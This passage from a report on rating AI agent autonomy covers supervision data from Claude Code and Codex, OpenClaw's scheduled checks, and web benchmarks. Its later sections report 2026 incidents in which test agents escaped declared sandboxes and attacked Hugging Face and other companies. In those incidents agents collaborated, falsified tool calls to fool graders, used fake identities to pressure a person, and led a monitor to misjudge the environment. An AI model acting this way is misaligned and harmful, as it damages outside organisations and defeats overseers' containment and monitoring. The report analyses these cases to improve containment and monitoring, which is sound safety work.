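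Variants B and C get identical grades, although B can spend $1,500 unsupervised and C can only look up flights. This is because the actions attribute treats all preset tools alike, whether they look up prices or make payments. Stein's categories would separate these two variants, since a flight search is perception and a payment is action. But they would not separate the original from variant B, because the two have the same tools and differ only in whether the user approves the payment.

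## Agents in use: who starts the work and who approves it

Permitted autonomy is the most that a product's design and settings let an agent do alone. Exercised autonomy is what the agent does alone in practice, which also depends on the settings its users choose and how closely they watch. Documents and code are good evidence of permitted autonomy. For example, an inspector can tell from variant B's code that it pays without approval, but not whether its user watches it work. Assessing exercised autonomy requires records of use, which few developers publish.

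### Thirty products rated from their documents

Staufer and colleagues listed 95 candidates for their index by asking three chatbots research questions and checking the answers against existing lists. To qualify, an agent had to meet the standards for autonomy, goals, interaction and generality, be open to the public, and be usable without software engineering skills. It also needed some sign of impact, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Thirty products qualified by the cut-off date, 31 December 2025.

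Staufer and colleagues based their minimum for autonomy on two scales that don't match well. They required level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, at which a person gives input only on critical decisions, and treated it as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, at which the person is a collaborator. But a collaborator plans with the agent and can take over at any point, which is closer to A.2.

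Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They tried the interfaces where they could but ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation instead of the code. For platforms that customers use to build agents, they rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. The ratings therefore describe the autonomy that a product permits, and usually the upper end of it.

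A second researcher reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the group had to settle disagreements about only 37. Reviewing an existing entry is easier than rating from scratch, so the low number of disagreements is weaker evidence of reliability than the kappas from the code inspection pilot. Developers also had four weeks to send corrections, but Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

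### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

The index uses Feng and colleagues' five levels, from the user as operator (1) to the user as observer (5). The usual level depends heavily on the type of product:

| Type | Products | Usual level | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 | Sends a request, waits for the result, then sends the next |
| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | Starts the task, and in some products approves logins and payments |
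| Enterprise, during design | 13 | 1–2 | Chooses the triggers, actions and limits |
| Enterprise, once running | The same 13 | 3–5 | Often none, because an event such as a new email starts the work |

Many products operate at several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Claude Code at levels 1 to 4. Claude Code resembles a simple chatbot in its planning mode, but with automatic approval on, it can take many steps and stop only when it needs clarification. A single level could not describe both modes.

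Browser agents score high mainly because users have few chances to redirect them. ChatGPT Agent asks the user before a checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries on once it has started. An enterprise agent's autonomy level can change even if its abilities stay the same. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval, which puts it at level 5.

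Lassiter and Bent, by contrast, write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two claims are compatible because their definitions differ. Level 5 in the index means that the user cannot take part during a task, even a simple one. On the scale that Lassiter and Bent reproduce from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight.

### What the documents leave out

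Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps are concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields are empty. The share of safety fields left empty is 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The types of agent that reach level 5 are the ones whose developers disclose least about safety. For 25 of the 30 products, the developer has published no results from its own safety tests.

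The index lists a documented way to pause or stop the agent for twenty products. It lists none for four others, even though they run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. These four may still have a stop button, because the index distinguishes "none found" from a confirmed absence. A product that users had no way to stop would fall outside Feng and colleagues' scale, since even a level 5 user has an emergency off-switch.

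None of the 45 fields records how often users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions. Developers have that information, and Anthropic has published most of what is public.

### How users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic used two sets of records in its February 2026 study. The first was a random sample of tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same task. The second came from interactive sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a task from start to finish.

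A turn in Claude Code begins when the model starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

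People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by the 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Some of these unusually heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

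Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent in 32% of cases. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

### When the agent stops to ask

On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic lists the most common reasons for these stops:

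| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offering a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Requesting missing passwords or access | 12% |
| Getting approval before an action | 11% |

Choices and clarifications (48%) roughly fit the consultant's role for the user, while requests for access and approval (23%) fit the approver's role. An agent can therefore move between levels 3 and 4 during a single task, whatever level its design suggests.

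These stops reduce exercised autonomy even when the product would have let the agent continue. But they are less dependable than an enforced approval step because the model has to detect that it needs help. The figures don't show how often it should have asked for help and didn't.

Supervision seems lighter in the API records. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, 67% for highly complex ones, and 73% overall. Anthropic treats the overall figure as an upper limit because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. At least 27% of calls therefore had no visible human involvement, although some customers may have reviewed the results later.

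### What one company's records cannot show

The February study covers only Anthropic's models. Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can test a result before using it. A user who lets an agent edit code unsupervised may not let it send money, so the approval figures are a poor guide to how people would use an agent that books travel.

Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make more calls per task. If a coding agent makes 500 calls per task and a booking agent makes ten, then on average each coding task contributes 50 times as many calls to the sample as each booking task. Anthropic can't correct for this without knowing which calls come from the same task.

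*SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding sessions from open-source developers, includes supervision that an interruption rate does not count, because users sometimes correct the agent after it has stopped. In one session, the agent reported that it had fixed a problem, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. In another, which the rate would count, the user asked for an edit to a text file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

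The best later comparison is OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, inside and outside OpenAI. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67% of users at other organisations never had two agents working at once, compared with 11% of users at OpenAI. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's users had at least five running at once. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had it working for 2.5 hours in total, while the top 1% had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock.

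Nearly the same product can thus lead to very different amounts of exercised autonomy. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and receive training. Someone running five agents at once also can't watch each one closely. But the running times measure unsupervised work only indirectly. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for its user to answer counts as active, and they exclude jobs that scripts run without interaction, which may be the least supervised of all. The main results also leave out how often users approved or interrupted Codex.

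Users are also requesting larger tasks. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these times from the requests, so the figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

### When software takes over the approvals

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of whole plans. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

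A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the actions were safe. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals with a planted error, much as Hsu and colleagues propose. During a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

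The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. The fall during a session is more informative because everyone worked in the same kind of environment. It suggests that asking for approval more often can make each one less useful.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a model called a classifier checks each tool call in the user's place and sorts it as safe or risky. It blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89%). If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

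Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and some of its other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Claude Code's auto mode is hard to rate on scales that define control by what the user does. The user sees far fewer actions, yet the system may block more of the dangerous ones. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, Claude Code would probably stay at level 4, because it can still ask for help. A profile could record both changes if it had separate scores for human approval and automatic checks.

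### OpenClaw and work that nobody requested

These figures for Claude Code and Codex all describe sessions that a person started. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name, can also start work on a timer. It runs on its owner's computer, uses a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram.

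The agent can do a wide range of tasks. It can run commands on the computer, owners can connect it to email, calendars and other online services, and skills extend it to further tasks. Small businesses use it to research potential customers and check websites. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, includes an isolated environment for untrusted code, but the owner has to turn it on.

Earlier versions of OpenClaw had a "heartbeat" that by default ran the model every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, to see whether anything needed attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that ordinary scheduled jobs have replaced it. The first setup now creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. It waits until the agent is idle and can finish silently if there is nothing to report. The owner can change its instructions, limit it to certain hours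 or delete it permanently.

Each job can have private notes, such as a checklist, which the agent can update during a run. One check can therefore change what the next one looks for. If the checklist is deliberately empty, the job skips the check, but if the owner never wrote one, the check still runs.

The owner's settings determine when OpenClaw's model runs, and the model determines whether anything is worth doing. OpenClaw thus combines two of the types that Bui and Evangelopoulos distinguish, agents that run on a schedule and agents that judge for themselves whether to interrupt. It would probably fail Presgraves's test, because it would do nothing without messages, schedules or outside events.

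In a case from February 2026, a computer science student said he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to websites for agents. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening possible matches. He had given it a general goal but had not asked it to find him a date, so it is hard to say whether the agent started a new task or chose an unexpected way to do the one he gave it.

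Like OpenClaw, many of the enterprise agents in the index can start without a new request, because they respond to events. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes hosted agents that run on a schedule, which one customer uses to check its public catalogue periodically.

### Which schemes can place OpenClaw

The index doesn't cover OpenClaw, which was only five weeks old at the cut-off date. By March 2026 OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub, over twelve times the index's threshold for open-source projects. It might still have failed the requirement that people can use it without technical expertise, since one of its maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

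The ratings below are the author's own. They assume that the owner has connected email and a browser, lets the agent run commands, leaves the proactive check on and requires no approvals.

| Scheme | Rating | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Fully autonomous | Same rating if it acts only on request |
| Interface | Level 5 | How much the owner controls through settings |
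| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.4, E.4, GC.4, G.3 | No separate score for initiation; E.4 needs the repaired matrix |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Assumes that a user made a request |
| Safin and Balta (agency) | Level 5 | Covers what it can change, not when it starts |
| Cihon and colleagues | Highest for actions, environment and human in the loop | The published rules use AutoGen's settings |

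Interface's single level works fairly well for OpenClaw because generality, control by the system and environment access are all high. Its liability rule fits less well because it shifts more responsibility to developers at level 5, but OpenClaw's owner chooses the model, connected accounts, skills and schedule. The developers of the free software may never learn how a particular owner has set it up.

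Feng and colleagues' level 4 applies because the owner can still message the agent while it works, but the level does not show that the agent may have started the work itself. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes "low-autonomy, high-initiative" agents in a text editor that notice a writer's latest changes and comment on the claims in them. They start without being asked but have only a small supporting task. An OpenClaw agent that could only read a calendar and send its owner reminders would be similar.

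Anthropic's usage scores seem to mix the two properties. Anthropic had a model rate the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, without fixed criteria for each score. Routine system checks during "heartbeat checks" averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while small jobs such as restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4 for autonomy. A reservation may involve more choices than a status check, but a person has usually just asked for it.

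### The travel agent's permitted and exercised autonomy

The four versions of the travel agent differ in what they permit, but their users could narrow or even reverse those differences. The last column gives an invented user for each version.

| Version | What the product permits | What one user does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pays only after approval | Approves every payment within two seconds, unread |
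| A: copied sites | Pays fake money only after approval | Approves everything, because nothing is at stake |
| B: no approval | Pays alone | Watches the browser and closes it if the hotel looks wrong |
| C: search only | Searches alone | Checks the results and books by hand |

Variant B permits more autonomy than the original, yet this user supervises it more closely. The developer couldn't learn this from variant A's test records, because people may approve fake payments more freely than real ones. The developer would learn more by planting errors in the original's approval requests. The results might be better than those for Claude Code, because the travel agent asks once per booking and its request looks more like a plan than a single command.

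Suppose the developer adds a scheduled check, so that the original agent reads its user's calendar every 30 minutes, finds a conference and plans the trip overnight without being asked. It still can't pay without approval, so its permitted autonomy over payments is the same. But the $1,500 limit was part of the user's request, so the agent will have to choose its own budget unless the developer moves the limit into the orchestration code or the job's standing instructions.

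## Closed tests, live websites and the 2026 incidents

A developer would probably test variant A of the travel agent, which runs on copied sites, before releasing the original. Success in that test does not guarantee that the original will do well on live sites, which differ from copies in ways that affect both the agent and the scoring. The test itself could also hurt people. In 2026, several AI developers found that agents in supposedly closed tests had broken into real organisations' systems.

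### Copied websites and live ones

WebArena, a benchmark that Carnegie Mellon researchers released in 2023, uses working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites.

| | WebArena | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 812 | 300 |
| Sites | Copies of a few types of site | 136 live sites |
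| How success is judged | A program checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site | People judge each run, or a model does so from screenshots |
| Can a tester repeat it exactly? | Yes, after resetting the sites | No, because the sites keep changing |

Success is harder to verify on a live site than in a closed test. A tester who runs a copied shop can check its database for the right order, but on a live site the tester sees only what appeared on the screen. Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge that picks out the key screenshots from a run, and it agreed with human judges more often than earlier automatic methods did. But a confirmation page can look right even if the booking is wrong, and neither a person nor a model could tell from the screenshot.

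The best agent in WebArena's original paper completed about 14% of the tasks. In 2025, Xue and colleagues found that most agents completed about 30% of tasks on live sites. These results don't show that live sites are easier, because the models were about two years apart and the tasks were different. Measuring the effect of using a copy would require giving one agent the same tasks on a live site and on a copy of it.

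Later in 2025, Kapoor and colleagues ran 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, using 12 models and two sets of orchestration code. The best result was 42.3%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison of orchestration code is still useful. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the tasks with one set of code and 36.7% with the other, a difference of ten tasks that could easily be chance. But the first set cost $1,577 to run and the second cost $246. A score on live sites therefore describes a whole system, and a developer who changes the orchestration code after a test can't assume that the results still apply.

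Xue and colleagues traced many failures to mishandled limits on numbers or dates, too little exploration of the site, and too much reliance on keyword searches. A test on copied sites could reveal all of these. If the travel agent tends to ignore the $1,500 limit, it will probably do so on a copy too. A copy is much less useful for finding problems caused by the site's owner, such as a redesigned checkout page or an airline's decision to block AI agents.

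Live testing also has limits, because fully testing a purchase on a live site means buying something. Testers who want to avoid this must stop the agent before it pays, so they may be able to fully test its most consequential action only on a copy of the site.

### Adding tools from other fields

Many tests are also narrow. Lassiter and Bent point out that each benchmark in Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard measures a specific ability, such as competitive programming. An agent could do very well on one without being able to do anything else.

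A test of generality has to cover several fields in the same setting. General AgentBench, from *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), draws 496 tasks from seven existing tests: 189 for search, 130 for coding, 102 for using tools and 75 for reasoning. It leaves out tasks that take only a few steps. Some of its samples are small, so a moderate drop in score between a narrow test and the combined one could be chance. For example, if an agent succeeds at half of the 50 tasks from one coding test, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

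*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models across a wide range of business and consumer uses and found that different models are strong in different fields. An assessor therefore can't measure generality by testing one field thoroughly and assuming that the rest will be similar.

Extra tools can also make an agent worse at a job it could already do, because it has more chances to choose the wrong one. A success rate may hide this if the agent still finishes by a clumsy route. Lassiter and Bent describe a more sensitive measure, the Tool Dexterity Index:

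index = total tool-use score ÷ number of opportunities to use a tool

The best available choice scores 1, ignoring a better tool scores −0.5 and misusing a tool scores −1. Suppose the travel agent has only travel tools, and it chooses well nine times and misuses a tool once. Its index is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. The developer then adds tools for email, spreadsheets and coding. The agent chooses well seven times, ignores a better tool twice and misuses a tool once, so its index falls to (7 − 1 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5. It might still book the right trip with either set of tools.

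When a scheme rates generality by counting fields, adding tools raises an agent's count immediately. But nobody knows whether the agent is still reliable in its original field until someone repeats the original test with the new tools connected.

### Test agents that reached real systems

Lassiter and Bent also note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an extreme case in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

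The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They had access to one internal service, which they needed for installing software, and they used it to reach one another, the internet, Hugging Face's servers and eventually some of OpenAI's own research computers.

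OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through the internal service and about 700 joined the attack. Each agent had been instructed to use only the specified flaw. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task.

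The test's design contributed to this. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority took no part in the attack, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board at the time did. An agent's behaviour when alone poorly predicted its behaviour once it could read other agents' messages.

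The attack was also pointless, because the agents had already worked out the flags and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found them. The agents had assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would check this, and they searched Hugging Face largely for clues about that program.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. An outside company, Irregular, built all of the tests. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

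- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- An internal research model lost access to its target, which had shut down on schedule after 24 hours, and broke into unrelated systems nearby.
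- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. This rate isn't a good estimate of how often an agent leaves an open test environment, because in many of the other runs the agent may have had no way to leave.

Meta's disclosure followed in August. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark and quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular's misconfiguration had given the model internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation. Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google had confirmed a similar case, in which its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran.

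The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because AISI had deliberately given its test agents internet access. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that one agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

| Tester | Declared environment | What the agents reached | What the agents had been told |
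|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No internet, no contact between agents, one internal service | One another, the internet, Hugging Face, OpenAI's research computers | Use only the specified flaw |
| Anthropic | Simulation with no internet | The internet and several organisations' systems | They had no internet access; nothing about which systems were off limits |
| Meta | Test without internet access | The internet and one company's systems | Unclear |
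| Google | Test run by Irregular | Three companies' systems | Unclear |
| UK AISI | Internet access allowed | Real people and organisations | Unclear, though AISI called the actions unsanctioned |

These five cases are not independent evidence of how often closed tests leak, because one supplier's mistake can affect several developers. The news report that Willison quotes links Irregular to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and Irregular's spokesperson told ABC News that Meta's incident involved a problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. The OpenAI case is better evidence that agents can get through a working barrier, because those agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

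### Declared boundary, actual reach and belief

An environment score could describe any of three things. The declared boundary is what the tester believes the agent can reach. The actual reach is what the agent can reach in practice, including through other systems and agents. The agent's belief is where it appears to think it is, judging by its reasoning and actions.

Most of the schemes don't specify whether they mean the declared boundary or the actual one. Someone rating an agent from its documentation will record the declared boundary. Someone who also reads the code will learn about settings such as containers, but may still miss a connection outside the program. In the Anthropic case, even an assessor who interviewed everyone involved would have been misled, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

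Actual reach is the right thing to score for estimating possible harm, but it is also the hardest, partly because it can change during a run. The internal research model had a working target for the first 24 hours and began attacking other systems only after losing it, so a check of its behaviour on the first day would have found nothing wrong.

Reach also depends on other agents. An OpenAI agent seemed isolated because it could contact only an internal service, but so many other agents used that service that it became a way for them to share credentials and methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that personal agents linked by email and shared documents could create the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads between systems. If he is right, scoring each agent separately could miss most of the danger.

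An agent's reach also depends on its ability, since the same barrier might contain a weak agent but not a strong one. Schemes that score environment and capability separately treat the environment as fixed, but the environment of OpenAI's agents depended partly on what they could break into. A developer who puts a better model in the same test environment would need to check the environment again, even if its settings hadn't changed.

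In the AISI case, the agents' actual reach matched the declared boundary, because they were supposed to have internet access. The problem was how they used it. An accurate environment score would have shown AISI that serious harm was possible, but a rating scheme would need to record separately which actions the agent was authorised to take. For example, researching a company online and testing its security require much the same access but very different permissions.

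### How much the agent's belief matters

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. If so, a clearer prompt might have solved most of the problem. By September, after more analysis, Anthropic had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

Anthropic showed each tool call's output from the Claude Mythos 5 incident, without the rest of the record, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. It had the same evidence but interpreted it very differently after hours of work on the task.

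Anthropic also edited the record at chosen points and ran the model again from there:

| What Anthropic changed | What Claude Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to its plan | Its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went out of bounds in about 45% |
| Added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
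| Added a reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

The first row suggests that a model's recognition of a real target is a weak safeguard on its own. Making the model much more likely to acknowledge that a target was real barely changed its actions. Telling it so directly worked much better, but in a real incident nobody is likely to do that, because the tester doesn't know that the environment is open. The last two rows matter for rating control, since an instruction can become less effective after only a few more steps, whereas a block in the orchestration code applies equally to every action.

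The behaviour of the other two models Anthropic studied in depth depended more on what they seemed to believe. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Near the end, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, however, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. When Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real, it stopped in every run.

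Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway, because it wrongly assumed that any system it could reach under the right name was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A score for belief about the environment would have rated Opus 4.7 as well informed despite its mistake about permission.

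Belief is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. It acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of answers shortly after it committed to publishing the package, but in close to zero by the time it published it. An assessor who asked only once could get very different results depending on when and how they asked.

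Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words to look for signs that it believed the environment was real. They found such signs in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce plausible but wrong explanations. For most of the other results, language models graded the answers, and people couldn't check them all.

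Uncertainty about what a model believes also affects monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They would have caught the other two main incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checked the destination of each connection would not have relied on that reasoning.

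It is hard to test whether newer models would do better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. Nobody knows how often they would mistake real systems for simulated ones and act harmfully as a result. A more realistic test would give a better answer, but the most realistic one would expose real companies to an attack.

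These rates do not apply to ordinary agents. The models had instructions to break into something, ran without the safeguards of released products, and in the Anthropic cases worked for 10 to 34 hours. An AI agent booking travel that finds an unexpected open connection has no comparable reason to attack it. However, it is still difficult to predict how ordinary agents will behave outside a test from how they behave inside it.

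### Full autonomy in a closed environment

Feng and colleagues think the observer level may be justified in a closed environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, since they also require robust alignment and very limited capabilities.

The incidents don't refute either position, because the environments were not actually closed. They do show that declaring an environment closed is weak evidence that it is. If "closed" means declared closed by the tester, the Anthropic tests would have met Feng and colleagues' condition. The condition is sound if "closed" refers to what the agent can actually reach, but someone then has to establish this before the agent starts and keep checking while it runs.

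The limit on capabilities in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version would have excluded all of these agents. The limit is sensible because a less capable agent is less likely to break through a barrier, but it also rules out the tests for which developers most need closed environments. Developers run these tests to learn what a new model can do, so they can't require proof beforehand that its capabilities are limited. They often switch off the model's usual safeguards to get an accurate answer, and Anthropic accepts that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

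Limited capabilities would not have prevented every incident either. The Claude models in the first three cases mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. A much weaker agent could have done some of the same damage through the same open connection.

An observer's off-switch helps only if the observer notices a problem in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a way to stop their agents. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. The agents gained control of Hugging Face servers on 11 July, and the alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. Anthropic found its January incident in August.

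The records can also be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls the agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small experiments, and the agents appeared to be trying to fool the scoring program, not people. Even so, a scheme that gives an agent credit for keeping logs should take into account whether the agent can alter them.

Requiring a person to approve actions even in closed tests isn't practical when tens of thousands of agents run in parallel, some for days. METR's researchers had only about 1,300 transcripts to review, but these were so long that they relied on AI agents for much of the reading, and the agents made mistakes. Automatic checks are more realistic. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block actions while a model is working, reliably catch the behaviour from its incidents. That is encouraging, though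 Anthropic already knew what the monitors needed to find.

Letting the agent give up may also help. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit in every run within four turns of losing its target. At a later point, while it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs. An exit therefore seems to work best before the agent starts looking for alternatives. This option is much like a self-driving car's ability to pull over when it can't continue, and it was especially important in ExploitGym because the benchmark included unsolvable tasks.

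Full autonomy in a closed environment is still defensible on these terms, but the tester has to do more than declare the environment closed. They need evidence of what the agent can actually reach, an automatic stop if it connects to anything outside, and records that it can't change.

### The travel agent on a leaking test network

Suppose variant A books 47 of 50 trips correctly on copied sites. This is good evidence that it can follow a budget and match dates, but weaker evidence about the original, which will face new page layouts, changing prices and airlines that block it.

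Suppose a misconfiguration connects variant A's network to the internet. One of the copied hotel sites goes down, and the agent finds the real site instead. The developer still believes the environment is closed, and the prompt still describes every site as a copy. The author's ratings below show which schemes would rate this case differently from the original variant A.

| Scheme | Rating from the declared boundary | Rating from the actual reach |
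|---|---|---|
| Interface's level | 2 | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues' autonomy level | 4 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy, repaired matrix | E.1 | E.3 |
| Safin and Balta's agency level | 2 | 4 |
| Cihon and colleagues' environment grade | Lowest | Middle |

Feng and colleagues' level stays the same because the user still approves payments. The agency level rises to 4, rather than the original agent's 5, because a real site would reject the fake money. But the agent doesn't need approval for reservations that require no payment, so over 50 test runs it could reserve dozens of real rooms that nobody intends to use.

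The developer might not notice for some time because the test records would show successful bookings, as expected. The first sign of trouble might be a complaint from a hotel. A simple and more reliable check could use a separate program on the same network to try to open a real travel site before each run and every few minutes during it. If the site opened, the orchestration code would stop the agent.
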